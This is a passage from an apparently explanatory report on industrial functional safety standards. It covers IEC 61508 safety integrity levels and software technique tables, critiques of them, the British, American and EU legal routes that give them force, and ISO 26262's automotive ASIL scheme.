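The longest interval that meets the target is 10,000 hours, or a little under 14 months. If the company recorded only "SIL 2" and forgot the target, it could test every two years and expect about 75% more overfills than it had decided to tolerate. Engineers can look up such results in the tables that IEC (1997) printed in its draft guidance on hardware and software, which cover tests every six months, every year and every two years.

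The result is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If the original estimate is wrong and the tank would overfill once a year, the trip would need SIL 3. If instead that estimate is right, but the company also has an alarm and an operator who stops the flow nine times out of ten, the trip would need only SIL 1. Each factor of ten changes the required SIL by one level, so a company that wants to save money has a reason to be optimistic about its other protection.

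The drafters limited this in two ways. Under the general part, a company may treat two forms of protection as independent only if it has met certain conditions or shown by analysis that they are unlikely to fail together. The 1995 draft also required a company to develop its control system to the standard if it wanted to claim that the system would cause a dangerous demand less often than once in ten years.

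### Requirements that a calculation cannot replace

Brazendale says the standard recognises the danger of "the numbers game". Adding a second trip to the tank illustrates the danger. If either trip could stop the overfill and they failed independently, the average probability that both would fail on demand would be about (λT)²/3, or 0.00003 with yearly tests, which is in the SIL 4 band. But if one failure in ten disabled both trips, perhaps because they shared a power supply, that probability would be nearly 0.0005, which is only SIL 3.

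The 1995 draft therefore also stated how many faults a system must survive. It was stricter for components such as microprocessors, which can fail in unpredictable ways:

| SIL | What the draft required of a system with such components |
|---|---|
| 1 | Proof tests must find dangerous faults that nothing else detects |
| 2 | Also survive one fault, unless the system can detect a fair share of its own faults |
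| 3 | Survive one fault if the system detects most of its own faults, and two if it does not |
| 4 | Survive two faults and detect most of its own faults |

The draft also had a table of designs that would satisfy each level. A company using a single controller for a SIL 1 function had to test it every month if the controller was poor at detecting its own faults, but could wait four years or more between tests if it was good at this. At SIL 2, even the better controller needed a test every six months, but two of them working in parallel could go three years between tests.

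Either of the two controllers could shut the plant down, so false alarms would cause a shutdown about every 0.8 years, compared with every 1.6 years with a single controller. Higher safety integrity levels therefore cost companies money in lost production as well as in extra equipment.

The general part of IEC 61508 lets a company rely on a single SIL 4 system only if analysis and testing have explicitly demonstrated that the system meets its target, or if the company has both extensive experience of the components in similar conditions and enough relevant failure data. When one computer performs several functions, the company must treat all of the computer's hardware and software as having the highest SIL of any of those functions, unless it can show that the functions are sufficiently independent. This gives companies a reason to keep safety functions separate and simple.

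### The software tables

No calculation like the one for the tank exists for software, as a note in the general part accepts. The software part instead gives companies 19 tables of techniques. Each technique has a grade for each SIL, as in these examples from IEC's 1997 draft:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured programming | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Coding standards | R | HR | HR | HR |
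| Restricted version of the programming language | – | – | HR | HR |
| Tests based on the structure of the code | R | R | HR | HR |
| Formal methods for specifying requirements | – | R | R | HR |
| Statistical testing | – | R | R | HR |
| Retesting the complete system after a change | – | R | HR | HR |
| Software that reconfigures itself after a fault | – | NR | NR | NR |

HR means "highly recommended", R means "recommended", NR means "not recommended", and a dash means there is no recommendation for or against the technique. A company that omits an HR technique or uses an NR one must record its reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

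The burden grows quickly with the level. In the table on detailed design, 3 of the 9 entries are highly recommended at SIL 1, and all 9 at SIL 4. But some entries are alternatives, and a company has to satisfy only one of them. At SIL 4, for example, it can choose formal methods, semi-formal methods such as state diagrams, or the "structured methods" that are already highly recommended at SIL 1. The table does not rule out structured methods at SIL 4, but an assessor could object that they are too weak, since the company must select techniques appropriate to the level.

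Structural coverage is another example of this flexibility. Unlike DO-178B, the 1997 draft of IEC 61508 recommended tests based on the code's structure without saying how much of the code they had to exercise. The 2010 edition is more specific and highly recommends MC/DC at SIL 4. However, in the copy of that edition published by the Italian standards body CEI (2011), the annex of detailed tables that includes structural testing is only informative, whereas it was binding in the 1997 draft.

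### Records and assessors

The standard is stricter about what a company must write down. Before validating a system, the company needs a plan that states who will do the work, the methods they will use and the criteria for passing. Afterwards it must record the version of the requirements it used, the tools and their calibration, and any result that differed from what it expected. If it carried on despite such a result, it must record why. For software, it must also track the source code, tests, tools and reused components, and record who approved each change.

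An assessor then judges whether the system is safe enough. IEC (1998) sets out in tables how independent the assessor must be, at minimum. For hardware and software design, someone else in the same department may assess a SIL 1 function, but SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. A large company can use an internal organisation for this if its management and resources are separate. For SIL 2 and SIL 3, the requirement depends partly on how novel and complex the design is. DO-178 requires only that people do not check their own work.

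The assessor matters more than under a fixed list of requirements, because the company needs the assessor's agreement to leave out a highly recommended technique. The software part of IEC 61508 also states that choosing techniques from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity. Assessors are to consider whether the methods work well together and suit the problem, and whether the developers fully understand them. A careful assessor can therefore reject a project that has used every listed technique, though a lenient one can accept weak reasons for omitting several.

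### The objection to SILs for software

A SIL specifies a range of failure rates for hardware and a selection of techniques for software. But safety integrity is supposed to cover both. IEC's overview says the concept includes systematic failures "such as software", so the program in the tank trip has a numerical target even though nobody calculates it. The whole trip may fail on at most 0.005 of demands. With yearly tests, the hardware accounts for 0.0044 of this, leaving about 0.0006 for the software and every other systematic cause. If the program failed on one demand in a thousand, the trip would miss its target, but the hardware calculation would still show a pass.

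Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, argues that software must generally inherit a target from the hardware level, and describes "a culture of denial" about this. He objects that the standard sets software targets that companies cannot show they have met, then asks them to follow a list of methods instead. His objection does not depend on software lacking a failure rate.

Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, makes the same complaint as Thomas, that nobody has shown that the methods deliver the reliability each level calls for. Even if somebody did, there would be no reason to expect the boundaries between levels to fall at exact powers of ten. He also repeats Thomas's point that the standard gives no advice on developing software for functions that may fail no more than once in 10,000 hours. This is because that target is below SIL 1,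 though it can be hard to achieve and important for safety.

To estimate the gap between real code and what SIL 3 requires, Ladkin quotes John McDermid, a specialist in software safety, who says typical safety-critical code has about one error per thousand lines. Some organisations using highly integrated formal methods had achieved one error in 25,000 lines. SIL 3 allows a continuously operating function no more than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Ladkin reasons that any remaining error might cause a dangerous failure, so even the better code falls far short of that limit.

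This comparison is weaker than his main argument because errors per thousand lines and failures per hour are different quantities. A program with several errors can run for years if the inputs that trigger them never occur. Treating every error as dangerous is a cautious assumption, but it does not give a failure rate. The figures show that careful companies can write code with far fewer errors, but not how much of the improvement comes from the techniques in the tables. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, points out that a company's record also reflects its culture and how long its staff stay. He knew of no reliable figures for software at SIL 1 or above that depended on methods alone.

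The tables are also vague about what counts as using a technique. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, imagines a summer intern who uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements. The company could then say it had applied formal methods, even if the intern had misunderstood the requirements or the company later changed the design. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques, while other entries refer to a single one, so two companies could tick the same entry after doing very different amounts of work.

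Ladkin's most radical claim, in his 2013 paper, is that software methods should not be graded at all. He considers any method known to produce good software best practice at every level. But methods cost money, and a company with a limited budget will want to use the most expensive ones where a failure would do the most harm. Ladkin wrote in the 2008 paper that some companies produce better software for less money with formal methods. If so, they have little reason to avoid these methods at SIL 1, but that would not justify abolishing the grades for other expensive work, such as retesting an entire system after a small change.

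The objection also applies more to some functions than to others. Engineers could test the tank program statistically, like the Sizewell B shutdown computer. About 7,700 realistic demands without a failure would give 99% confidence that its probability of failing on a demand is at most 0.0006. Such testing is not feasible for a continuous SIL 4 function. Yet the tables highly recommend statistical testing at SIL 4, where it often cannot work, and merely recommend it at SIL 2, where it often can.

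### The case for a graded list

Defenders of the tables can point out that the drafters claimed less for them than the critics suggest. The 1997 text says that, other things being equal, a highly recommended technique is more effective than a recommended one, and that too many factors affect software for anyone to give a formula for combining techniques correctly in every application. Brazendale describes the approach as controlling the factors that influence software integrity, including quality assurance, architecture and the choice of techniques. None of these statements promises that a company will achieve a particular failure rate.

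Judgement is also hard to avoid. In 2010, Ladkin proposed replacing the software levels with three that companies could confirm by testing, at about 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Confirming the strictest level with 99% confidence would take 460,000 hours without a failure, which is over 52 years on one machine or about six months on a hundred. If software had to be more reliable than that, a company would have to test it to the strictest level and also present evidence that it had specified, designed and coded the software correctly. Ladkin wanted rigorous demonstrations at each step but had not yet worked out what evidence would be appropriate. His scheme would therefore still rely on an assessor's opinion for the most critical software, though that opinion would be more about the software itself than the process behind it.

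Bev Littlewood and John Rushby offered a partial solution, which Ladkin describes in his 2011 paper. It applies to a system with a complex main channel and a very simple backup that can bring it to a safe state. Since two programs may share the same mistakes, engineers cannot just multiply their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the probability that the main channel fails by the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault at all. They then add an allowance for causes that could affect both:

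C + (1 − C) × P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

In Ladkin's example, C is 10⁻⁵ and the other two probabilities are each 10⁻³, so the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor can reach this figure without testing either channel to 10⁻⁵, but must be 99.9% confident that the backup is perfect. Nearly all of the figure also comes from the assumed value of C. Engineers who use this method state their judgement explicitly as a number, but they still have to justify it.

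The better defence of IEC 61508 is that it made companies do work that others could inspect. An auditor cannot measure whether a SIL 3 program will fail once in ten million hours, but can check whether the company analysed the hazards, decided how to test the software before testing it, and used people who understood the methods. These checks are useful even if the boundaries between the levels are arbitrary. Ladkin himself accepts that engineers need some way to mark how critical a component is, that SILs do this imperfectly, and that removing them could be counterproductive.

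He also wrote that one could see the standard as "a triumph of consensus-building" or as an example of what goes wrong when there is little consensus to build on. The software tables support both descriptions. Committee members could agree that some techniques were better than others and that dangerous systems needed more of them, but not on how much reliability the techniques would provide, because nobody knew. As a result, the standard required companies to do and document a lot of work, but to prove much less about the finished program.

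The IEC has since moved some way towards Ladkin's position. In August 2024 it published a technical specification on using mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software. This addresses his complaint that companies had to show how they worked instead of what their software would do. But the specification is a separate document, and the tables of the 2010 edition are still in force.

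## Legal routes that gave IEC 61508 force in process plants and machinery

IEC 61508 gets its force from broader legal duties. British employers must reduce risk, American chemical plants must follow good engineering practice, and machines sold in the EU must be safe. A company can use IEC 61508, or a sector standard derived from it, to show that it has met these duties. No general law in Britain, the United States or the European Union requires companies to follow the standard, and nobody issues a type certificate for a refinery's safety systems. Customers, however, often insist on the standard.

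### Relevant good practice in Britain

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the British duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" as equivalent to reducing them to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Breaking this duty is a crime. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* explains that the prosecution must establish that the employer exposed people to a risk before the burden of proof passes to the employer under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

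Working out from first principles what is reasonably practicable is difficult, so HSE usually looks for good practice instead. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a company applies them appropriately to a relevant case. HSE expects companies to apply relevant good practice "as a minimum".

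If a company departs from an Approved Code of Practice, a court will find it at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in another way. IEC standards do not have this legal status. They belong to a wider group of documents that HSE may choose to recognise as good practice.

HSE's *Functional safety* calls the British edition of IEC 61508 the general benchmark of good practice. It names IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 for process plants, as the benchmark for that industry. Ladkin explains that a sector standard, where one exists, takes precedence over IEC 61508.

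A company may control its risks without following recognised good practice, but HSE will want assurance that the risks are no greater than they would have been had it done so. The FAA asks for something similar from a company that proposes an alternative to DO-178. In both cases, the company has no measured figure for software to match. HSE is supposed to consider how much control a practice achieves before recognising it, and for software it has to rely on engineering judgement.

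A company that follows the standard may still have to take further measures if an accident could harm many people and the standard does not fully cover the circumstances. In such cases, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure, which limits what a company can gain from an optimistic calculation.

According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a company that fully meets the duty by following good practice does not need to weigh risks and costs explicitly, although the legal duty remains. In 2008 a parliamentary committee worried that "reasonably practicable" was unclear and could increase the burden on employers. A recognised standard makes the duty more predictable, and some companies probably welcomed it for that reason.

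HSE's guidelines for inspectors on ALARP date from 2001, with minor updates in 2003. HSE is reviewing them but does not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable (HSE, 2025).

### Major hazard sites

Sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances face stricter rules. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, known as COMAH, an operator must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must demonstrate to the authorities that it has done so. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, operators of the most hazardous sites should include this demonstration in a safety report.

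The authorities examine the report and send the operator their conclusions. If the measures for preventing accidents are "seriously deficient", the authorities must prohibit the site, or the relevant part of it, from operating. They can do this before a new plant starts up. An operator planning a modification that requires a revised report must submit the revision before making the change. These powers are the closest British equivalent to the FAA's power to refuse a type certificate.

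However, the authorities use them to judge a whole site, and safety-system software is a small part of that. HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* says that inspectors also look at subjects such as electrical power and equipment that could ignite an explosive atmosphere. It adds that HSE's inspectors for offshore installations and for machinery may use different benchmarks.

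An operator that cannot demonstrate compliance can expect more frequent inspections, which take up its staff's time. The trade magazine PWE says the authorities can also issue an improvement or prohibition notice, or prosecute.

COMAH gave companies a practical reason to adopt IEC 61508 early. According to Charnock (2001), in *IEC 61508*, the engineering contractor AMEC did so because its projects would then produce a record of their hazards and of how the engineers had reduced the risks. AMEC's clients needed much the same information for their COMAH reports.

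### Plants older than the standard

The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Systems* (2011) points out that most process plants are older than IEC 61508. A rule that applied only to new plants would therefore not have covered most of the industry.

HSE expects companies to compare an existing plant with current good practice and make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable. If a standard becomes stricter, a company should consider whether it can bring the plant up to the new version. It may not have to do everything HSE would expect of a new plant, but it should look for partial solutions.

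Some companies thought inspectors were going further than this. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reports on a seminar at which many delegates were concerned about how HSE was applying IEC 61508. One complained that some inspectors used it as "a de facto regulation", and that some seemed to apply it retrospectively to relay systems they had already accepted. Felix Redmill of Newcastle University, who taught courses on the standard, replied that HSE did not demand its use, but he thought using it might help persuade HSE that a company valued best practice.

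Redmill was right about the law, but the delegate described the practical effect on new plants more accurately, because a company that ignored the standard would have to justify its own approach. HSE's guidance does not support automatically applying the whole standard to old plants. If inspectors were doing so, the delegate's complaint was fair, though remarks at one seminar cannot show how often it happened.

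### Good engineering practice in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. The rule requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA took this phrase from comments on the draft rule. OSHA deliberately did not incorporate all the relevant consensus standards into the rule, so employers have to choose which ones to use.

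In November 1999 ISA asked OSHA about S84.01, ISA's 1996 standard for safety systems in process plants. OSHA (2000) replied that it considered S84.01 good engineering practice because it was a national consensus standard. An employer would satisfy OSHA on safety systems if it documented its choice of S84.01, met all of the standard's requirements and complied with the related parts of the rule. OSHA relied on the consensus process to show that engineers accepted the standard, and its letter contains no technical assessment of S84.01.

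The letter was about S84.01, an American standard that ISA had developed alongside the IEC draft. In 2004 ISA replaced S84.01 with a modified version of IEC 61511, which brought the American standard closer to IEC 61508. Control Global's *OSHA endorses ISA-84 standards* reports that OSHA accepted this version as good engineering practice too.

OSHA said S84.01 was not the only acceptable benchmark. Employers also had to decide for themselves when a plant needed a safety system, because the standard did not cover that. But OSHA warned employers outside the process safety rule that they might violate their general duty to provide a safe workplace if their safety systems did not conform to S84.01 and this created hazards that could seriously harm employees.

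OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016) explains how inspectors should apply the rule. In August 2026 the memorandum was still on OSHA's website with no notice that another policy had replaced it. An employer may choose a published standard or write its own, if that standard represents good engineering practice. If the chosen standard does not control all the hazards, the employer must add measures that control the rest. OSHA also warns that picking individual provisions from several standards might leave hazards uncontrolled, because committees write the requirements in a standard to be used together.

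Once an employer has chosen a standard, OSHA presumes a violation if the employer departs from an applicable requirement that uses "shall", though the employer can explain why its approach is still good practice. If the employer departs from a "should", OSHA makes no such presumption, and the inspector has to evaluate what the employer did. A committee member who persuades colleagues to change "shall" to "should" therefore removes the presumption for every American plant that adopts the standard.

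The same applies to non-binding annexes, where the drafters of IEC 61508 put many of the methods they could not agree on. OSHA thinks employers should read and consider such material but does not treat it as mandatory. Companies sometimes treat it as mandatory anyway. Foord, Gulland and Howard (2011) complain in *Ten Years of IEC 61508; Has It Made Any Difference?* that some companies insisted on a particular risk assessment method from a non-binding part even when it did not suit the problem.

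OSHA is more lenient than HSE about old equipment. When a committee makes a standard stricter, OSHA does not require an employer to upgrade unless the new edition explicitly applies to existing plants. The employer must still document that equipment built to outdated standards is designed, maintained, inspected, tested and operating safely.

### European machinery law

The EU's Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to design control systems so that hardware or software faults do not create hazardous situations. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess it, prepare a technical file and declare that it meets the directive. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) explains that the directive sets minimum health and safety requirements and that harmonised standards supply the specifics.

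European standards bodies write harmonised standards to support EU law, and the European Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a machine meets a listed standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Authorities can still challenge the machine if they have evidence that something is wrong. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show how the machine meets the directive.

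The list of harmonised standards for machinery includes EN ISO 13849-1 and EN 62061, which both deal with the safety of machine controls. It does not include IEC 61508, mainly because that standard is too general. A harmonised standard has to correspond to particular requirements of the directive, whereas IEC 61508 covers protection systems in any industry and does not set how much risk is tolerable. EN 62061 applies the approach of IEC 61508 to machines. EN ISO 13849-1 has a different origin and its own grades, but refers to IEC 61508 for some of the most critical software.

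HSE also paid for a method of assigning SILs to the control functions of machines. HSE's *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)* reports that the method was accepted for a non-binding annex of IEC 62061.

The directive lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves, so Fresz and colleagues go too far when they say that an independent body certifies companies or products against these standards. For products the directive treats as more dangerous, including certain presses and the logic units that carry out safety functions, manufacturers need an outside assessment unless they have followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Following those standards can save them the cost and delay of an outside assessor.

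From 20 January 2027 the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the directive. It keeps the presumption of conformity but makes several changes:

- Software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component even if a company sells it separately.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create a hazard.
- For six categories of product, an outside body must take part in the assessment even if the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards. Two of these categories cover safety functions that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour.
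- If the standards bodies fail to deliver a suitable standard that the Commission has requested, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" of its own, which also give a presumption of conformity.

The last change reduces a committee's power to delay. Companies that block a demanding standard may end up with specifications they had less chance to influence.

### Contracts, certificates and insurers

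A customer can require IEC 61508 without waiting for a regulator. AMEC had predicted that plant owners would ask for it, and by 2001, a year after the IEC published the last parts, Charnock reported that most enquiries from potential clients referred to it. AMEC also expected the standard to help it win business and show due diligence if something went wrong. This is one contractor's account of a service it was selling, but it suggests that buyers were spreading the standard very early.

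A manufacturer has a test house assess and certify a sensor or controller, and customers can use the results in their own calculations. But a SIL applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve, so a plant cannot comply just by buying certified parts.

A certified component can also bring testing costs that are not obvious from its certificate. Clive de Salis, a consultant at the 2002 seminar, explained that a manufacturer can tell the test house how often its product needs testing. A cheap component might qualify for a high SIL only if the plant tests it several times a year. He advised buyers to specify the shortest interval between tests that they would accept. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 makes this problem easier to spot because, according to Foord and colleagues, it requires a safety manual with information on failure rates and testing for every item that a manufacturer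 claims is compliant.

Certificates save customers work, but a company with good evidence can use equipment that has no IEC 61508 certificate. In a worked example in Process Engineering, the equipment maker MTL used two trip amplifiers without certificates, and justified them with failure data and the fact that either one could open the safety valve. MTL did this even though the same article told readers that designers must use certified equipment for functions with a SIL.

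Insurers have a financial interest in preventing accidents, and at least one, the American commercial insurer FM, certifies equipment to IEC 61508 through its subsidiary FM Approvals. There is little public evidence that insurers often refuse cover or charge more because a plant has ignored the standard, so insurance is probably a weaker influence than customers' contracts.

### How the routes compare

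| Route | Who checks | When | What a firm that ignores the standard risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| British general duty | HSE inspectors, and a court if HSE prosecutes | Usually once the plant is running, or after an accident | Having to prove that its own approach was good enough; enforcement notices or prosecution |
| COMAH | HSE and the environmental regulators | Before start-up at the most hazardous new sites, and during operation | An order to stop operating if its measures are seriously deficient |
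| American process safety rule | OSHA inspectors, using the employer's records | At an inspection | A citation if what it did instead was not good engineering practice |
| EU machinery law | Usually the manufacturer; an outside body for some products | Before sale, with possible checks by authorities later | Losing the presumption of conformity, and sometimes having to pay for an outside assessment |
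| Purchase contract | The customer or a test house | Before purchase or on delivery | Losing the sale |

COMAH is the strongest legal route because it lets the authorities shut down a plant. EU machinery law applies earlier and to far more products, but most manufacturers check their own work. Employers have the most freedom to choose a standard under the American rule, but they must then follow it closely. A customer can penalise a supplier fastest through a purchase contract, but only if the customer cares about the standard and knows enough to check.

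None of these routes matches aviation certification, which requires a check before an aircraft enters service. A British factory outside COMAH, or an American chemical plant, might ignore IEC 61508 and its derivatives for years before an inspector asked about its safety systems. How seriously such a company took the standard would depend partly on how likely it thought an inspection or accident was.

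### Buncefield and Texas City

Two accidents in 2005 made both seem more likely. In March an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. In December a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. The high-level alarm and the trip that should have stopped the filling had failed, according to Foord and colleagues. *How functional safety helps to save lives* (Erdmann, 2008) reports that nobody died but that the fire took four days to put out and 20 tanks collapsed.

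Buncefield was already subject to the major hazard regulations, the strongest British route, yet a basic safety function still failed there. The official investigation board recommended that similar sites install automatic overfill prevention systems that meet IEC 61511. HSE cites both accidents to explain why its inspectors examine control systems. In the United States, OSHA began a national inspection programme for refineries in 2007, and later said that this and other enforcement work had shown the need for its guidance on good engineering practice.

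Foord and colleagues attribute growing awareness of functional safety partly to HSE's promotion of the sector standards and to publicity from major accidents. They say HSE's efforts led many companies to adopt the standards or update their internal guidance to match. They were consultants in the field and do not say how many companies changed. Erdmann put the functional safety market at $850 million in 2007 and expected it to grow by $50 million, or about 6%, in 2008. That is steady growth rather than a rush to comply, though the article does not say what the market includes.

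The accidents probably strengthened an existing trend, since AMEC's clients were asking for IEC 61508 four years earlier. They partly support Thomas's view that industries make major improvements only after a disaster and an official inquiry. But the committees had finished the standards before Buncefield, so the investigators could recommend specific requirements straight away instead of asking the industry to start negotiating them.

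## How ISO 26262 and other sector standards changed the requirements

IEC 61511, the standard that the Buncefield investigators recommended for fuel depots, is one of several that committees have adapted from IEC 61508. IEC 61508 was meant to be adapted in this way, but each adaptation also gave an industry another chance to bargain over the requirements. IEC committees have to keep to the principles of IEC 61508, but the committee for cars belonged to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and had more freedom. Its standard, ISO 26262, came out in 2011.

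### Why carmakers wanted their own standard

IEC 61508 assumes that a separate system protects people from the equipment, such as a chemical reactor. Ross (2016), in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles*, explains that under this model both have to fail before anyone is in danger. Car brakes don't fit the model, because the function the driver wants is also the one that can cause a crash. ISO 26262 dropped the idea of "equipment under control" and lets engineers treat a vehicle function as safety-related in its own right.

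There were commercial reasons too. According to the chipmaker Renesas, IEC 61508 did not suit an industry with many suppliers and tight limits on space, weight and cost, and car companies struggled to follow it in full or to justify deviating from it. Ladkin mentions a concern that process plants had influenced the standard too heavily. The standard's lifecycle has a stage for installing and commissioning a system, which for a car may only mean sending it to a dealer.

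The industry already had some guidance. The British motor industry group MISRA published guidelines in 1994 that included safety integrity levels, according to its *Functional safety*, which traces ISO 26262's idea of "controllability" partly to those guidelines.

Ross, who worked for the supplier Continental Teves, was in the German group that started the international standard. German companies took notice when IEC 61508 became a German standard in 2001, and carmakers and suppliers formed a working group. By 2004 the group had outlined a standard and was contacting committees abroad, especially in France. The ISO committee first met in Berlin in autumn 2005. France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and Japan, the United States, Sweden and Britain also took part. JARI, a Japanese institute, had studied electronic control systems for its government since the 1990s. According to its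 paper *Joint research activity for ISO 26262*, it began working on the standard through a Japanese group it joined in 2005. In Ross's account, industry started the work on ISO 26262, whereas regulators had started the work on DO-178B and IEC 61508.

Ross recalls that in 2005 everybody wanted a "lean standard", but they ended up with ten parts and about 1,000 requirements. Length alone doesn't make a standard strict, and Ross points out that ISO 26262 sets requirements without describing how to meet them. However, the National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, written just before the standard was approved, reports that a committee member at the supplier TRW expected the change to be difficult. He warned that even companies that already carried out many of the activities would have to reorganise and produce new documents. The industry committee's written requirements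 therefore went beyond what its members normally did, even though no regulator was in charge.

### Rating a hazard

ISO 26262 replaced the SIL with the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and give it three ratings:

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
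| 2 | Severe injuries, survival likely | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of driving time | – |

The standard combines the three ratings in a table, which is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. A rating of zero for any factor also means that no ASIL applies.

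Suppose a fault makes a car brake at full force on a motorway. The car behind could hit it at high speed, so severity is S3. Many people spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways, so exposure is E4. The driver can neither release the brakes nor control the car behind, so controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. If the company argues that at least 90% of following drivers would stop in time, controllability becomes C2 and the result falls to ASIL C. A controllability rating of C1 would lower it to ASIL B.

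A company could also lower the exposure rating by describing the situation more narrowly. For example, driving on a motorway with another car close behind might account for less than 10% of driving time, which would be E3. ISO 26262 tells companies not to divide situations so finely that the ASIL falls inappropriately, and the final ASIL must reflect the worst situation they examined.

The scheme is based on the idea that risk depends on severity, controllability and how often the hazardous event occurs. That frequency is roughly E × λ, where E is exposure and λ is the rate at which the system fails dangerously. Engineers rate the hazard without estimating λ, then use the resulting ASIL to decide how much work to do to keep λ low.

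The weak point is the evidence for the ratings. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the American road safety regulator NHTSA, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) objects that controllability depends on details such as the warning the driver sees. Companies usually rate hazards before designing those details, and testing drivers' reactions for every new vehicle would be expensive.

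The study considers a car with adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to keep its distance from the car ahead. If the driver takes a sharply curved exit without switching the system off, the radar may not detect the car ahead in time, and the two could collide. Using the standard's examples, Van Eikema Hommes rates this S3, E2, and C0 or C1, so a potentially fatal collision needs no ASIL. Another driving situation might still give the hazard a higher final rating. But the study found no clear evidence that drivers would find the situation on the exit so easy to control, and accidents with cockpit automation give reasons for doubt.

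Van Eikema Hommes suggests using severity alone, as DO-178C does, where good data are lacking. But the severity assigned to an aircraft failure often already assumes that the pilots will respond correctly, so DO-178C differs less from ISO 26262 than it seems to. IEC 61508 also let companies take exposure and the chance of avoiding harm into account. ISO 26262 made these allowances explicit, so an outsider can at least see which rating lowered the result.

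Automation should make it harder to claim the allowance for drivers, since a driver who is not steering may not react in time. In a study for NHTSA of automated lane centring, some hazards received different ASILs depending on the malfunction or the level of automation.

### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

Meeting ASIL D for a whole braking system would be expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two independent parts, which is called ASIL decomposition. If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A. One part can also keep ASIL D while the other needs only ordinary quality management.

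In the braking example, one program could calculate how hard to brake while a second blocked any command that made no sense. The company could then develop each to ASIL B. Both would have to fail before the car braked for no reason, provided that nothing could disable both at once. A shared power supply or a mistaken requirement that both teams followed could do that. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs is another reason to be cautious.

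The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives less credit than ISO 26262 for combining independent parts. Two parts of equal quality can raise the result by only one level, whereas under ISO 26262 two ASIL B parts can satisfy a requirement two levels higher. ISO 26262 partly compensates by keeping the original ASIL for the final integration, the independent reviews and the hardware targets.

### Hardware targets and MC/DC

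The hardware targets apply to each safety goal, such as preventing unintended full braking. They are only recommendations at ASIL B, and there are none at ASIL A:

| ASIL | Dangerous random failures per hour | Protection against single faults | Protection against hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ | At least 99% | At least 90% |

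The percentages are shares of the hardware's failure rate. An electronic throttle shows why there are two. The National Academies describe a common design in which two sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position and a second processor monitors the main one. If one sensor drifts, its disagreement with the other reveals the fault before it can do harm, which counts towards the first percentage. If the monitoring processor fails, the car drives normally and nobody may notice until the main processor fails as well. The second percentage limits faults of this kind.

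Like IEC 61508, ISO 26262 has tables that grade how strongly it recommends each software technique. It recommends MC/DC at ASILs A to C and highly recommends it at ASIL D. A company can accept lower coverage if it records a good reason, whereas DO-178C makes MC/DC an objective at Level A.

ASIL D has no exact equivalent among the SILs. Its limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and engineers usually compare it with SIL 3. It is unclear why the committee defined no level above ASIL D. The machinery standard IEC 62061 also stops at SIL 3, on the grounds that SIL 4 is not relevant to the risks normally associated with machines. The committee probably reasoned similarly about cars, since a single crash seldom kills as many people as a train collision or an explosion at a chemical plant.

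The argument is weaker for a whole fleet. A million cars that each run for an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the fleet would have three or four dangerous hardware failures a year for each safety goal, and a software fault could be in every car at once.

### What the first edition left out

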